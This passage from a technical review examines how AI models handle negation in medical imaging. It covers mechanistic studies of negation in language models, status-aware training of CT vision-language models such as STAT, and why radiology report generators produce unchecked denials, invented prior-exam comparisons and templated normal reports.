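Zhou and colleagues found that attention in the later layers was partly responsible. Attention brings information from earlier words to the position where the model predicts the next one, and in these layers it tends to promote words associated with "fly", whether or not the sentence negates it. To test this, they limited attention at the final position, from some layer onward, to the current word and an uninformative first one. Accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral. Accuracy on ordinary sentences hardly changed.

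These are the best results over all possible starting layers, so they may slightly overstate accuracy, and about a third of the answers were still wrong. But the models clearly compute something about negation that their answers don't fully reflect. In one model with saved copies from different stages of training, accuracy on negated sentences fell sharply at first and then partly recovered, which suggests that the shortcut forms early.

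A model could process "not a gas" in two ways. With suppression, it lowers the probability of words related to gas. With construction, it forms a representation of what "not a gas" implies and raises the probability of words such as "solid". Zhou and colleagues found evidence of both in Llama 3.1:

1. Early layers carry information about "not" to the position of the negated word.
2. Middle layers, especially around layer 14 of 32, carry a combined representation to the end of the sentence. For "not in Asia", this representation promotes "America".
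3. The same layers also suppress words related to the negated concept, but less often.
4. Later layers turn the combined representation into specific answers.

Signs of construction appeared in more than 80% of sentences and signs of suppression in more than 30%. The test was lenient because it required only one related word among the ten most promoted or suppressed words at any of several layers. Another language model judged which words were related.

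In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) give more weight to suppression. In the models they examined, negation weakened the parts that retrieve the original answer and promoted a favored alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris" for "What is not the capital of Spain?". This account predicts failure when a model's confidence in the original answer is very high, because the suppression is then too weak. The models did repeat their original answers more often when their confidence in them was higher. Both accounts include promoting an alternative, and their disagreement may reflect the different tasks, because "not a gas" suggests a specific alternative while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of possible answers.

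The studies agree more on where the process starts. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, also found that negation first merges with information about the relation in the question, such as "capital of", and reaches the final position in the middle-to-late layers. None of these studies used radiology text, so we don't know whether a language model represents "no cardiomegaly" as something like "normal heart size" or just suppresses "cardiomegaly".

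### Current multimodal models

Yoon and colleagues also tested recent commercial models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted a negation, and counted how often the model repeated its original answer, which was now wrong. The first two columns cover two sets of image questions, and the last averages the results for these and four sets of text questions.

| Model | Same answer, GQA images (%) | Same answer, PTR images (%) | Same answer, all six sets (%) |
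|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6 | 42.9 | 52.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.3 | 31.4 | 39.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 22.5 | 27.5 | 37.4 |

These error rates are high for October 2026, although neither commercial model is its developer's strongest. The rates may overstate the problem in ordinary use, since people rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake in the question.

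The task also differs from what radiology requires. A model that answers a negated question wrongly may still judge correctly whether "no pneumothorax" is true of an X-ray. Sammani and colleagues rely on a similar ability when they use multimodal models as judges, but they ask plain questions about whether an object is present. A direct test would give current multimodal models both versions of the MedNeg-Bench questions, which are already in a form these models can answer.

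## Supervising each finding with its status

A labeler can convert "No pneumothorax" into the name of a finding, "pneumothorax", and a status, "absent". Training then lowers the image's score for "pneumothorax". The model never receives the word "no", so it doesn't have to understand negation to learn from the sentence. This resembles training a classifier on extracted labels, but the model takes the finding's name as text, so it can also score findings that aren't on a fixed list.

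### MedKLIP and KAD

*MedKLIP* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses RadGraph, a program trained on reports annotated by radiologists, to reduce each sentence in the MIMIC-CXR reports to a finding, its position and whether it is present. The model compares the image with descriptions of 75 common terms and predicts whether each one is present. The training loss covers terms described as present or absent in the report, and skips those that are uncertain or not mentioned.

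On ChestX-ray14, MedKLIP's zero-shot AUROC was 0.768, compared with 0.730 for CheXzero, which matches images with report text. A version of MedKLIP trained only on whether each finding is present, without positions or descriptions, still reached 0.750. MedKLIP and CheXzero also differ in architecture, so the labels may not explain all of the gain.

*Knowledge-enhanced Visual-Language Pre-training on Chest Radiology Images* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) added contrastive training to this approach in a model called KAD. Unlike MedKLIP, KAD treats every unmentioned finding as absent. Without the network that predicts whether a named finding is present, KAD's AUROC on ChestX-ray14 fell from 0.789 to 0.672. The choice of extractor mattered much less. AUROC was still 0.773 with a crude rule that labeled a finding absent if its sentence contained "no", "none" or "normal".

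Both models learn to answer queries that name a finding but not its status. This helps explain why they scored "There is no X" almost exactly like "There is X" in the previous section's tests.

### Cheaper labels for CT

Language models have made it cheap to extract statuses from CT reports too. In *More performant and scalable*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2025) labeled 18 findings as present or absent in about 50,000 CT-RATE reports for $3. They trained an image encoder on these labels and then used ordinary contrastive training. Zero-shot AUROC on CT-RATE was 83.8, compared with 73.1 for CT-CLIP, an earlier model trained on whole reports.

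*GreenRFM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such labels with the same data and architecture. Contrastive training alone scored 80.6. Training the image encoder on the labels raised the score to 83.8, and also using them for the text encoder and the shared space raised it to 84.8.

### How STAT works

STAT, which Durugöl and colleagues presented in November 2026, uses every finding in the report instead of a list of 18. It also compares each finding with small parts of the scan instead of one summary of the whole scan.

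1. A language model rewrites each sentence as one or more typed findings. Each has a name, a status, a location and details such as size.
2. Names with nearly the same meaning are merged, which leaves about 14,600 concepts for CT-RATE. As with the CheXpert labeler, one present mention makes a concept's status present.
3. An image encoder processes the scan as about 180,000 patches, each covering 12 by 12 millimeters of a slice, and a text encoder processes each name. Both encoders stay frozen, meaning that training doesn't change them.
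4. A small trainable layer on each side maps patches and names into a shared space and computes the similarity $a_i$ between the name and patch $i$.
5. STAT combines these similarities into one score for the scan:

$$s = \tau\left(\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{a_i/\tau} - \log N\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of patches and $\tau$ is a constant learned in training. This formula gives more weight to the best-matching patches than an average does. Suppose a nodule covers 20 of 180,000 patches, and those 20 have a similarity of 0.6 while the rest have 0.1. The nodule raises the average by only 0.00006. With $\tau = 0.05$, its value at the start of training, the nodule raises $s$ by 0.06, about a thousand times as much.

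The status then determines the target $y$ and the weight $w$ in the loss for each finding:

$$\ell = -w\log\sigma\big(y\,(t s + b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $t$ and $b$ are also learned. If $p = \sigma(ts+b)$ is the predicted probability that the finding is present, the loss is $-w\log p$ for a positive target and $-w\log(1-p)$ for a negative one. The invented report describes an X-ray, but the calculation would be the same. The predictions in this table are made up:

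| Finding | Status | Target $y$ | Weight $w$ | Prediction $p$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | present | +1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| Pneumonia | absent | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Pneumothorax | absent | −1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Atelectasis | uncertain | none | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Enlarged heart | unmentioned | −1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Rib fracture | unmentioned | −1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

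The patient's heart is enlarged, so the prediction of 0.6 is reasonable. Training still lowers it, but only 30% as strongly as if the radiologist had reported that the heart was not enlarged.

A separate loss supervises the location. The report places the effusion on the left, so this loss trains the patches that best match "pleural effusion" to match "left side" better than "right side".

The language model records statements that something is normal as present findings. For example, it records "Heart size is normal" as "normal heart size, present" rather than "enlarged heart, absent". An enlarged heart therefore counts as unmentioned for that scan, although the radiologist effectively ruled it out.

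### The weight for unmentioned findings

MedKLIP ignores unmentioned findings, but STAT needs them because radiologists never report many of its concepts as absent. For example, most CT-RATE training reports describe a normal trachea, and none deny that finding. Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* that a model trained only on positive labels can minimize its loss by always predicting "present". One of their remedies, which STAT also uses, is to treat unlabeled categories as negatives with reduced weight.

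The reduced weight also offsets some of the effect of omitted findings. In the earlier example, reports mentioned 60% of enlarged hearts, and a classifier that treated the rest as absent gave an image with an 80% chance of enlargement a score of only 48%. If no report states that the heart is normal, the best score with a weight of 0.3 is

$$\frac{0.48}{0.48 + 0.3 \times 0.52} \approx 0.75$$

This is close to the true 80%, but the same weight would give an image with a 10% chance a score of about 18%. A single weight can't be right for every finding, since radiologists omit some findings much more often than others.

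An older experiment on chest X-rays also supports treating unmentioned findings as probably absent. In *Boosting the rule-out accuracy of deep disease detection using class weight modifiers*, Karargyris, Wong and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier with separate outputs for "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax". If a report didn't mention pneumothorax, they set both targets to 0, with weights that added up to about 1. The best results came from giving 80–90% of the weight to the "pneumothorax" target. In one of their networks, this raised AUROC for "no pneumothorax" from 0.69 to 0.80 and left AUROC for "pneumothorax" at 0.81.

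### What each part of STAT contributes

Durugöl and colleagues compared different kinds of training text, keeping the scans, encoders and number of training steps the same. They tested on CT-RATE and on RAD-ChestCT, a set of scans from another hospital, which STAT was not trained on. All scores are AUROC.

| Training text | Compared with | CT-RATE | RAD-ChestCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reports | one vector per scan | 61.5 | 67.3 |
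| Whole reports | patches | 63.5 | 65.3 |
| Sentences | patches | 83.3 | 78.6 |
| Names without status | patches | 85.1 | 80.5 |
| Names with status | patches | 87.4 | 82.5 |
| Full STAT | one vector per scan | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| Full STAT | patches | 87.7 | 82.8 |
| Full STAT, negated mentions left out | patches | 87.5 | 82.7 |
| Full STAT, a fifth of statuses flipped | patches | 86.5 | 81.9 |

Splitting reports into sentences made the largest difference, about 20 points on CT-RATE. Some of this difference is probably due to the frozen encoders, because models that train their encoders learn much more from whole reports. CT-CLIP, for example, scores 73.1, well above the 61.5 in the table.

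Adding status to the names gained 2.3 points on CT-RATE and 2.0 at the other hospital. Three runs of STAT differed by about 0.1 points on each test, so this gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding status accounts for about half of STAT's lead over sentences. Location supervision and a rule for near-synonyms added 0.3 points, though they helped STAT find organs by name. The best-matching patch was inside the named organ in 58% of scans with them and 42% without them.

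Three of the 18 findings on CT-RATE, pericardial effusion, lung opacity and lung nodule, account for about three-quarters of what full STAT loses when it ignores status. Pericardial effusion alone accounts for almost half of the total loss.

### Why negated mentions do harm as positives

The version without status counts every mentioned finding as present, even in "No pericardial effusion". Most mentions of pericardial effusion in the CT-RATE training reports say it is absent, so about 92% of its positive examples are false. The table shows AUROC for pericardial effusion, along with the result when Durugöl and colleagues removed all the benchmark findings from the training text.

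| Training | CT-RATE | RAD-ChestCT |
|---|---|---|
| Full STAT | 94.8 | 87.5 |
| Names without status | 73.6 | 68.0 |
| Benchmark findings removed | 92.0 | 81.5 |

The model recognized pericardial effusions much better with no training on them than with training that ignored negation. With no such training, it could recognize most pericardial effusions because it had learned related concepts.

The score for pleural effusion fell far less, from 98.1 to 96.9 on CT-RATE, although about 83% of its positive examples were also false. A model trained without status learns to predict whether the report mentions a finding. Among scans without a reported pleural effusion, 64% of reports deny one, compared with 81% for pericardial effusion, so a mention is a better clue that the finding is present for pleural effusion than for pericardial effusion. Related concepts also help, since the model still scored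 96.6 for pleural effusion with the benchmark findings removed.

The harm from a negated mention depends on how training uses it. When Durugöl and colleagues kept only the sentences that state a present finding, AUROC changed from 83.3 to 83.6 on CT-RATE and from 78.6 to 78.5 on RAD-ChestCT. Using a sentence such as "No pleural effusion" as a positive match does little damage while the "no" is still in the text, but deleting the "no" and still treating the finding as present does cause damage.

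### Why they add little as negatives

Leaving negated mentions out of training lowered STAT's scores by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. If STAT drops "No pleural effusion", the finding becomes unmentioned in that scan, and the scan still serves as a negative example with a weight of 0.3. The experiment therefore compares strong negatives with weak ones and doesn't show that a model can learn without negatives.

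AUROC is also insensitive to this change because it depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, and lower weights for negatives tend to raise them all. Written denials could matter more to a hospital that needs accurate probabilities or a fixed cutoff for flagging patients.

In principle, a written denial is a safer negative than silence, because the radiologist may have left a visible finding out of the report. These tests are poorly suited to measuring that benefit because the labels for both CT-RATE and RAD-ChestCT come from reports and have the same omissions.

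### Why random errors in status do little harm

STAT lost only 1.2 points on CT-RATE when Durugöl and colleagues flipped a fifth of the statuses at random. This is surprising because reports deny some findings more often than they affirm them. For pleural effusion, flipping a fifth of the statuses would leave about 2,240 correct positive statuses and add about 2,660 false ones.

But random flips keep images in the right order. Suppose a finding has probability $p$ of being present in an image, and a share $r$ of all labels are flipped. The average label is then

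$$(1-r)\,p + r\,(1-p) = r + (1-2r)\,p$$

With $r = 0.2$, the average label is $0.2 + 0.6p$. Images more likely to show the finding still have higher average labels, although the differences shrink by 40%. With enough data, a model can still learn to rank images by $p$.

The tolerance for label errors disappears as $r$ approaches 0.5. When Li and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels for GreenRFM's image encoder, AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.529. When they flipped all of them, it fell to 0.135, which means the ranking was mostly reversed.

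Ignoring status does more harm than random flips because its errors all go in one direction, turning denials into positives. Real labelers also make systematic errors, such as misreading the same phrase in thousands of reports, so the test with random flips probably understates the damage from labeler errors.

### The similarity of "X" and "no X"

STAT puts the status in the target because its text encoder barely separates a finding from its negation. Durugöl and colleagues measured this for 43 findings. The median cosine similarity between "X" and "no X" was .84, compared with .55 between two different findings. For all 43, the closest match to "no X" was "X". *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes the same weakness in general-purpose text encoders.

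A smaller text encoder trained on report sentences still placed "no X" closest to "X" for at least 42 of the 43 findings. Similarity between "X" and "no X" fell from .90 to .79, but similarity between different findings fell more, from .62 to .34.

The encoder may still preserve the negation at a similarity of .84, since two vectors of length 1 with this similarity are 0.57 apart. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" shifts CLIP-style text vectors in a fairly consistent direction, although the usual similarity score reflects this shift poorly. This agrees with the evidence in the previous section that CLIP represents negation internally.

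STAT avoids the problem without solving it. When Durugöl and colleagues queried it with the pair "X is present" and "X is not present", AUROC fell from 87.7 to 80.3 on CT-RATE and from 82.8 to 74.4 on RAD-ChestCT. STAT never learned what "no pleural effusion" means, so a user looking for scans without one should search for "pleural effusion" and take the scans with the lowest scores.

### Limits of the evidence

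STAT is zero-shot only in the sense that it takes a text query and needs no classifier fitted to the benchmark's labels. Like most competing models, it is trained on the findings it is tested on. When Durugöl and colleagues removed those findings and their synonyms from the training text, AUROC fell to 77.9 on CT-RATE and 73.4 on RAD-ChestCT. Removing a similar amount of other text lowered AUROC by at most 0.2 points. STAT can therefore recognize some findings it was not trained on, but much less accurately.

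The drop varied widely by finding. On CT-RATE, consolidation fell from 92.7 to 73.8 and mosaic attenuation (a patchy pattern of lighter and darker lung) from 91.4 to 67.3, while pleural effusion lost only 1.5 points. A hospital searching for a rare finding shouldn't assume the average applies to that finding.

The comparisons also kept the image encoder frozen. When Durugöl and colleagues trained a small text encoder, typed findings still beat sentences by about five points, but nobody knows how large the lead would be with a trained image encoder. The choice of image encoder matters too. With one trained only on ordinary photographs, STAT scored 84.2 on CT-RATE, below several published models.

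A single language model extracted all the typed findings. A physician who co-wrote the paper checked 500 sentences from CT-RATE and judged 92% of the typed findings correct. Half of the findings with a wrong target came from the model recording "no lymph node of pathological size" as an absent lymph node, when the phrase means only that no lymph nodes are enlarged.

Even a perfectly extracted status reflects local reporting habits. Li and colleagues had Chinese radiologists reread CT-RATE scans labeled positive for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. By their own hospital's standards, the radiologists would have reported a hernia in only 33.9% of these scans. A model trained on the original statuses would flag many patients whom those radiologists would not.

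STAT has two scores on Merlin, the abdominal CT dataset, because the test was scored in two ways. The model scored 92.3 when the test compared scans where the report affirms a finding with scans where it denies it, and 88.9 when unmentioned findings also counted as absent. The paper labels the second result "unmentioned as negatives", which is easy to misread as a description of the training. In both cases, unmentioned findings were weak negatives during training.

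## Why report generators write absences they have not checked

A report generator takes an image and writes the report, including statements that findings are absent. It learns by predicting the next word of radiologists' reports. Much of that wording depends on information the image doesn't contain, and when the image doesn't settle what to write, the best guess is usually that something is normal.

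### What the image cannot determine

Nguyen and colleagues found that the indication strongly influences which absences a radiologist mentions. A generator that receives only the image therefore can't reliably predict which ones the radiologist would mention.

Other parts of a report depend on earlier scans, previous treatment, conversations between doctors, or what the radiologist knows about the patient when recommending a follow-up.

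To test whether the indication helps, Nguyen and colleagues built a two-part generator. An image classifier predicts which conditions are present, and a language model with 7 billion parameters writes the impression from that list and the indication. They also used another language model to remove or rewrite text in the training reports that neither the image nor the indication could support. For example, it changed "Resolved opacities in the left mid lung" to "No opacities in the left mid lung."

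The table compares three versions. Negative F1 measures how well the generated reports match the radiologists' reports on which of five findings they list as absent. The last column shows how many reports a keyword search flagged for content such as comparisons or recommendations.

| Training | Negative F1 | Reports with unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned reports and indication | 0.099 | 18.5% |
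| Original reports and indication | 0.096 | 32.2% |
| Cleaned reports, no indication | 0.065 | 12.8% |

Adding the indication raised negative F1 by about half, but the score remained very low, perhaps partly because the evaluation reports contain unusually few negative mentions. On test reports whose indication mentioned pneumothorax, where the mismatch with the training reports is smallest, the full model scored 0.268, while CXR-ReDonE, an earlier generator that uses only the image, scored 0.066.

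The model can also copy from the indication. One patient's indication included a previous pneumothorax, a catheter removed the day before, and a question about pneumothorax. The model wrote "Interval removal of the left pigtail chest tube without evidence of pneumothorax." Neither the indication nor the classifier's list of conditions specified a side, so the model must have guessed "left".

### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

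*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar, 2022) found that 76.3% of MIMIC-CXR reports contain at least one of 18 words that usually refer to an earlier examination, such as "unchanged", "stable" or "prior". The share of reports that do refer to one is somewhat lower, because "change" also appears in phrases like "degenerative changes". Generators trained on these reports write the same phrases even when they have no earlier image. One, for example, described the outline of the heart as "stable".

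These invented comparisons are common. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a generator on MIMIC-CXR and searched its reports for keywords that suggest a reference to an earlier exam. At least one keyword appeared in 51.6% of the reports, although the model never received an earlier image. A radiologist or resident checked 33 of the reports and found a reference to an earlier exam in 33% of them.

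A comparison can mislead in the same way as an unchecked absence. A clinician who reads "heart size is unchanged" will assume that someone looked at two images.

### House style

Generators also have to infer a particular hospital's writing style. In *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports*, Li, Renner and colleagues (2026) used a language model to derive a style guide from pairs of Stanford reports. They put the guide in the prompt and trained MedGemma on about 25,000 images paired with their reports. BLEU-4, which measures shared four-word sequences, rose from 0.006 to 0.308.

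The paper attributes most of this rise to format. Before training, the model didn't use the reference reports' five section headings or usual phrases, so even a correct report would have scored near zero. The study didn't measure clinical accuracy or include a model trained without the style guide. The result therefore shows how much text overlap depends on local conventions, but not whether the model got better at reading X-rays.

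Routine negatives are also part of a hospital's house style. Most CT-RATE reports describe a normal trachea, for example, so a generator trained on them will presumably do the same even at a hospital where radiologists rarely mention the trachea.

### Why next-word training favors the normal sentence

Suppose that 2% of the reports that mention pneumothorax affirm it, which matches the 98% negation rate in the Pittsburgh reports. The training loss for a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If a model ignores the image but has learned these percentages, its average loss on the choice between affirming and denying is

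$$-0.02\ln 0.02 - 0.98\ln 0.98 \approx 0.098 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. A model that read every image perfectly would have a loss of 0, so learning to see a pneumothorax can lower a model's loss by at most 0.098 nats.

Learning a radiologist's phrasing can reduce the loss much more, even when the phrasing doesn't matter to the patient. If half of the reports use "No pneumothorax" and half use "There is no pneumothorax", a model that can't predict which one comes next has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, which is seven times as much.

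The imbalance also affects what the model writes after training. With greedy decoding, a generator always picks the most probable next word. The odds that it will affirm a pneumothorax are

$$\frac{P(\text{present} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{present})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{absent})}$$

At a prevalence of 2%, the odds of a pneumothorax are 1 to 49, so the generator writes "no pneumothorax" unless the image raises the odds more than 49-fold. Suppose a faint line near the edge of the lung is 20 times as common in patients with a pneumothorax as in those without. The line raises the probability from 2% to 29%, which is high enough to need a closer look, but the generator still writes "no pneumothorax." A classifier with a cutoff of 10% would flag this patient. The generator could write "possible pneumothorax"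 instead, but nobody seems to have tested whether generators hedge in the right cases.

The size of the required shift varies widely between findings and datasets. The next table shows the same calculation for the CheXpert Plus counts from Li and colleagues and the CT-RATE counts given earlier, leaving out uncertain mentions.

| Finding | Share of statements that affirm it | Loss if the model ignores the image (nats) | Shift in odds needed |
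|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, example above | 2% | 0.098 | 49-fold |
| Pneumothorax, CheXpert Plus | 23.4% | 0.544 | 3.3-fold |
| Pericardial effusion, CT-RATE | 8.0% | 0.280 | 11-fold |
| Thickened esophagus, CT-RATE | 0.3% | 0.022 | 309-fold |

The calculation is simplified. A large pneumothorax may shift the odds far more than 49-fold, so the problem mainly affects subtle findings. But reports also combine findings, as in "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax". The generator writes "No" before naming any finding, so evidence of a pneumothorax has to outweigh a routine opening that suits most patients.

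The surveys in the first section suggest that clinicians take a mention of a finding as a sign that the radiologist looked for it. A generated "No pneumothorax" is worded exactly like a radiologist's, so it looks to the reader like the result of a check. If it is wrong, it may do more harm than not mentioning pneumothorax at all. *Positive, Negative, or Unmentioned* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites an error classification that rates denying a present finding as high risk and leaving an absent one unmentioned as low risk.

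They also counted these false denials in the output of earlier chest CT generators and found 33 to 64 per 100 reports. The same generators recovered only 11% to 25% of the positive findings in the radiologists' reports. About 71% of the statements in those reports are negative, so a generator can match much of the text while missing most of the positive findings.

### Template collapse in chest CT

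In the extreme case, a generator writes almost the same normal report for many patients. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues call this template collapse in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates* (2026). They compared four existing CT generators with their own system, CLarGen, on CT-RATE.

ROUGE-L measures text overlap by the longest sequence of words that two reports share in the same order. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over 18 findings, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one. The recall columns cover the rarest quarter and the most common quarter of the findings.

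| Generator | ROUGE-L | Macro-F1 | Recall, rarest | Recall, most common | Similarity to normal reports | Share of its most frequent report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMF | 0.388 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.187 | 0.918 | 20.8% |
| CT-CHAT | 0.382 | 0.189 | 0.035 | 0.207 | 0.877 | 28.9% |
| HULU-Med | 0.340 | 0.194 | 0.058 | 0.300 | 0.845 | 0.7% |
| Reg2RG | 0.245 | 0.185 | 0.088 | 0.195 | 0.923 | 0.3% |
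| CLarGen | 0.298 | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.622 | 0.730 | 1.8% |

SAMF has the highest text overlap and the lowest macro-F1, and it detected none of the rarest findings. Six different reports make up 80% of its output, while 1,204 make up the same share of the radiologists' output. CT-CHAT wrote the same report for 452 of 1,564 scans, describing a normal chest with no pericardial effusion or thickening. Of the 112 patients with a pericardial effusion, CT-CHAT reported the effusion in about one, and SAMF and Reg2RG in none.

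Counting copies misses some of the problem. Almost all of the reports from HULU-Med and Reg2RG have unique wording, but these generators detect few findings. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues therefore also measured how close each report's meaning is to that of a normal report. If $\phi(r)$ is the list of numbers that a text encoder assigns to report $r$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of real reports on scans without any of the 18 findings, their measure for a generated report $\hat r$ is

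$$\text{NBS}(\hat r) = \cos\big(\phi(\hat r),\,\bar e\big), \qquad \bar e = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{N}}\phi(r)$$

A normal bias similarity score near 1 means that a report resembles the average normal report. Reg2RG scores highest but rarely repeats itself, so it seems to describe normal chests in many different ways.

The measure is hard to interpret on its own, and the recall figures are more direct evidence. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues don't give a score for the radiologists' reports, which would also resemble normal reports to some degree because most of their sentences describe absences. Text encoders may also place "no pericardial effusion" close to "pericardial effusion", which would make normal and abnormal reports harder to tell apart.

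### Detecting findings before writing

The generators might miss findings because their image encoders are too weak to detect them. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tested this by pairing each of three image encoders in turn with a simple classifier, an ordinary generator trained to predict the next word, and CLarGen. They scored the results by macro-F1.

| Use of the encoder | CT-CLIP | Curia | HLIP |
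|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.385 | 0.464 | 0.512 |
| Ordinary generator | 0.189 | 0.184 | 0.193 |
| CLarGen | 0.342 | 0.431 | 0.486 |

Better encoders improved the classifier a lot but barely improved the ordinary generator. The encoders evidently detect many findings that the generator leaves out of its text, as the 49-fold calculation would predict. But generators aren't limited to 0.19. In a separate experiment, two newer language models that received the HLIP encoder's output directly reached 0.240 and 0.316.

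CLarGen separates detection from writing:

1. A small network examines the encoded scan and gives each of the 18 findings a probability $p$.
2. The system retrieves five reports of other patients, choosing reports that resemble the scan and contain the predicted findings.
3. MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters and no further training, writes the report from the list of present and absent findings and the five examples.

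In the second step, half of a report's basic score depends on its similarity to the scan and half on its findings. If $y_c$ is 1 when the report affirms finding $c$ and 0 otherwise, the findings score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_c p_c\,y_c}{\sum_c p_c} - \frac{\sum_c (1-p_c)\,y_c}{\sum_c (1-p_c)}$$

Suppose there are three findings, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. A report that affirms only the first scores 0.69, one that affirms the first and third scores 0.28, and a normal report scores 0. A bonus for findings that the chosen reports don't yet cover keeps the system from selecting five versions of the same case.

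CLarGen's macro-F1 was 0.486, compared with 0.194 for the best of the other generators, and it found rare and common findings equally often. This advantage remained when three other language models extracted the findings from the reports. CLarGen's text overlapped less with the human reports than SAMF's did, with a ROUGE-L of 0.298 against 0.388. Retrieving examples by image-text similarity alone raised ROUGE-L to 0.347 but lowered macro-F1 to 0.446.

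CLarGen does more than separate the two tasks. Its detector's training loss gives rare findings more weight, and the detector compares each finding's probability with a cutoff rather than with the probability of a normal sentence's wording. Separating the tasks makes both changes possible, but we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the weighting.

The gain in recall also comes with lower precision. CLarGen reports an average of 5.25 findings per scan, compared with 3.43 in the radiologists' reports, and its precision is 0.405, below CT-CHAT's 0.493. MedGemma rarely corrects the detector and repeats 84% of its false positives. Some of these false positives may be real findings that the radiologist left out, since the reference labels come from reports.

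CLarGen checks only some of the absences it reports. For each of the 18 listed findings, "absent" means that the detector didn't find it. But the reports also describe other features, such as the diameter of the aorta, and the language model never sees the scan. A sentence saying that the aorta is normal can come only from the other patients' reports or from the model's general knowledge of such reports.

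### Deciding which absences to state

CLarGen's detector labels each finding as present or absent, so it doesn't decide which absences are worth mentioning. ConDiff, the generator that Li and colleagues present in *Positive, Negative, or Unmentioned*, adds this decision. From the scan, it estimates three probabilities for each finding: that the radiologist's report affirms it ($p_2$), denies it ($p_1$) or doesn't mention it ($p_0$). If $p_2$ is above a cutoff, ConDiff plans to report the finding as present. Otherwise, it plans a denial only if

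$$p_1 > \lambda\,p_2 + \kappa\,p_0$$

The left side is the expected penalty for omitting a denial, with a penalty of 1 if the radiologist wrote it. The right side is the expected penalty for writing the denial, with a penalty of $\lambda$ if the finding is present and $\kappa$ if the radiologist didn't mention it.

To illustrate, let $\lambda = 5$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, and suppose that $p_2$ is below the cutoff in both of these cases:

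| $p_2$, affirmed | $p_1$, denied | $p_0$, unmentioned | Cost of silence | Cost of a denial | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.40 | write "no pneumothorax" |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.90 | leave it out |

Greedy decoding would choose the denial in both cases because it is the most likely option. ConDiff's rule leaves it out in the second, where a 15% chance of a pneumothorax makes the denial too risky.

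ConDiff then writes each planned statement in its own segment of the report, so the plan for each finding applies to the words about it. Li and colleagues report that ConDiff made the fewest false denials and had the highest F1 for positive findings on two chest CT datasets. A conventional generator that received the same plans as a text prompt scored significantly lower on two automated measures of report quality, so the plan alone doesn't account for all of ConDiff's performance.

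The classifiers behind the plan use only the scan, not the indication. ConDiff can therefore learn which absences radiologists usually mention for similar scans, but not which one this patient's doctor asked about.

### Changing the training text

Researchers can remove sentences that the generator has no way to support from reports, instead of changing the generator. Ramesh and colleagues edited 103 reports by hand and used them to train a small model to mark each word of a report to keep or remove. The model reduced the number of comparison words in MIMIC-CXR by 68%, but deletion sometimes left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours."

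They then built CXR-ReDonE, which assembles its output from existing reports, and compared versions trained on the original and the edited text. RadGraph-F1 rose only slightly, for example from 0.108 to 0.111. In the later tests by Nguyen and colleagues, 51.8% of CXR-ReDonE's reports still contained keywords for unsupported content, compared with 75.6% for the system it was based on.

Banerjee and colleagues used GPT-4 to edit about 20,000 reports, then compared two ways of training on them. Fine-tuning trains the generator to imitate the edited reports. DPO, which uses pairs of texts, trains it to prefer the edited version of a report to the original. One variant of DPO gave half weight to lines that didn't refer to an earlier examination, and another gave them no weight. The last column comes from the manual check of 33 cases.

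| Training | Lines with a comparison, per report | Reports with a comparison | RadGraph-F1 | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 1.34 | 51.6% | 0.201 | 64% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.28 | 56.0% | 0.260 | 61% |
| DPO | 0.42 | 27.4% | 0.194 | 64% |
| DPO, other lines at half weight | 0.28 | 20.9% | 0.175 | 85% |
| DPO, other lines ignored | 0.39 | 25.2% | 0.197 | 70% |

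DPO removed most of the comparisons, while fine-tuning had almost no effect on them. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better training text isn't enough and that the DPO loss is necessary. But GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the comparisons from their edited reports, which left 23,169 lines with a comparison in 19,806 reports, or 1.17 per report. The fine-tuned model wrote 1.28 per report, so it may have been imitating its training text.

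Nguyen and colleagues' results also suggest that cleaning the training text can reduce comparisons in generated reports. When given the indication as input, a model trained on the original text included a comparison in 23.5% of its reports, while one trained on cleaned text and given the same input did so in 13.0%.

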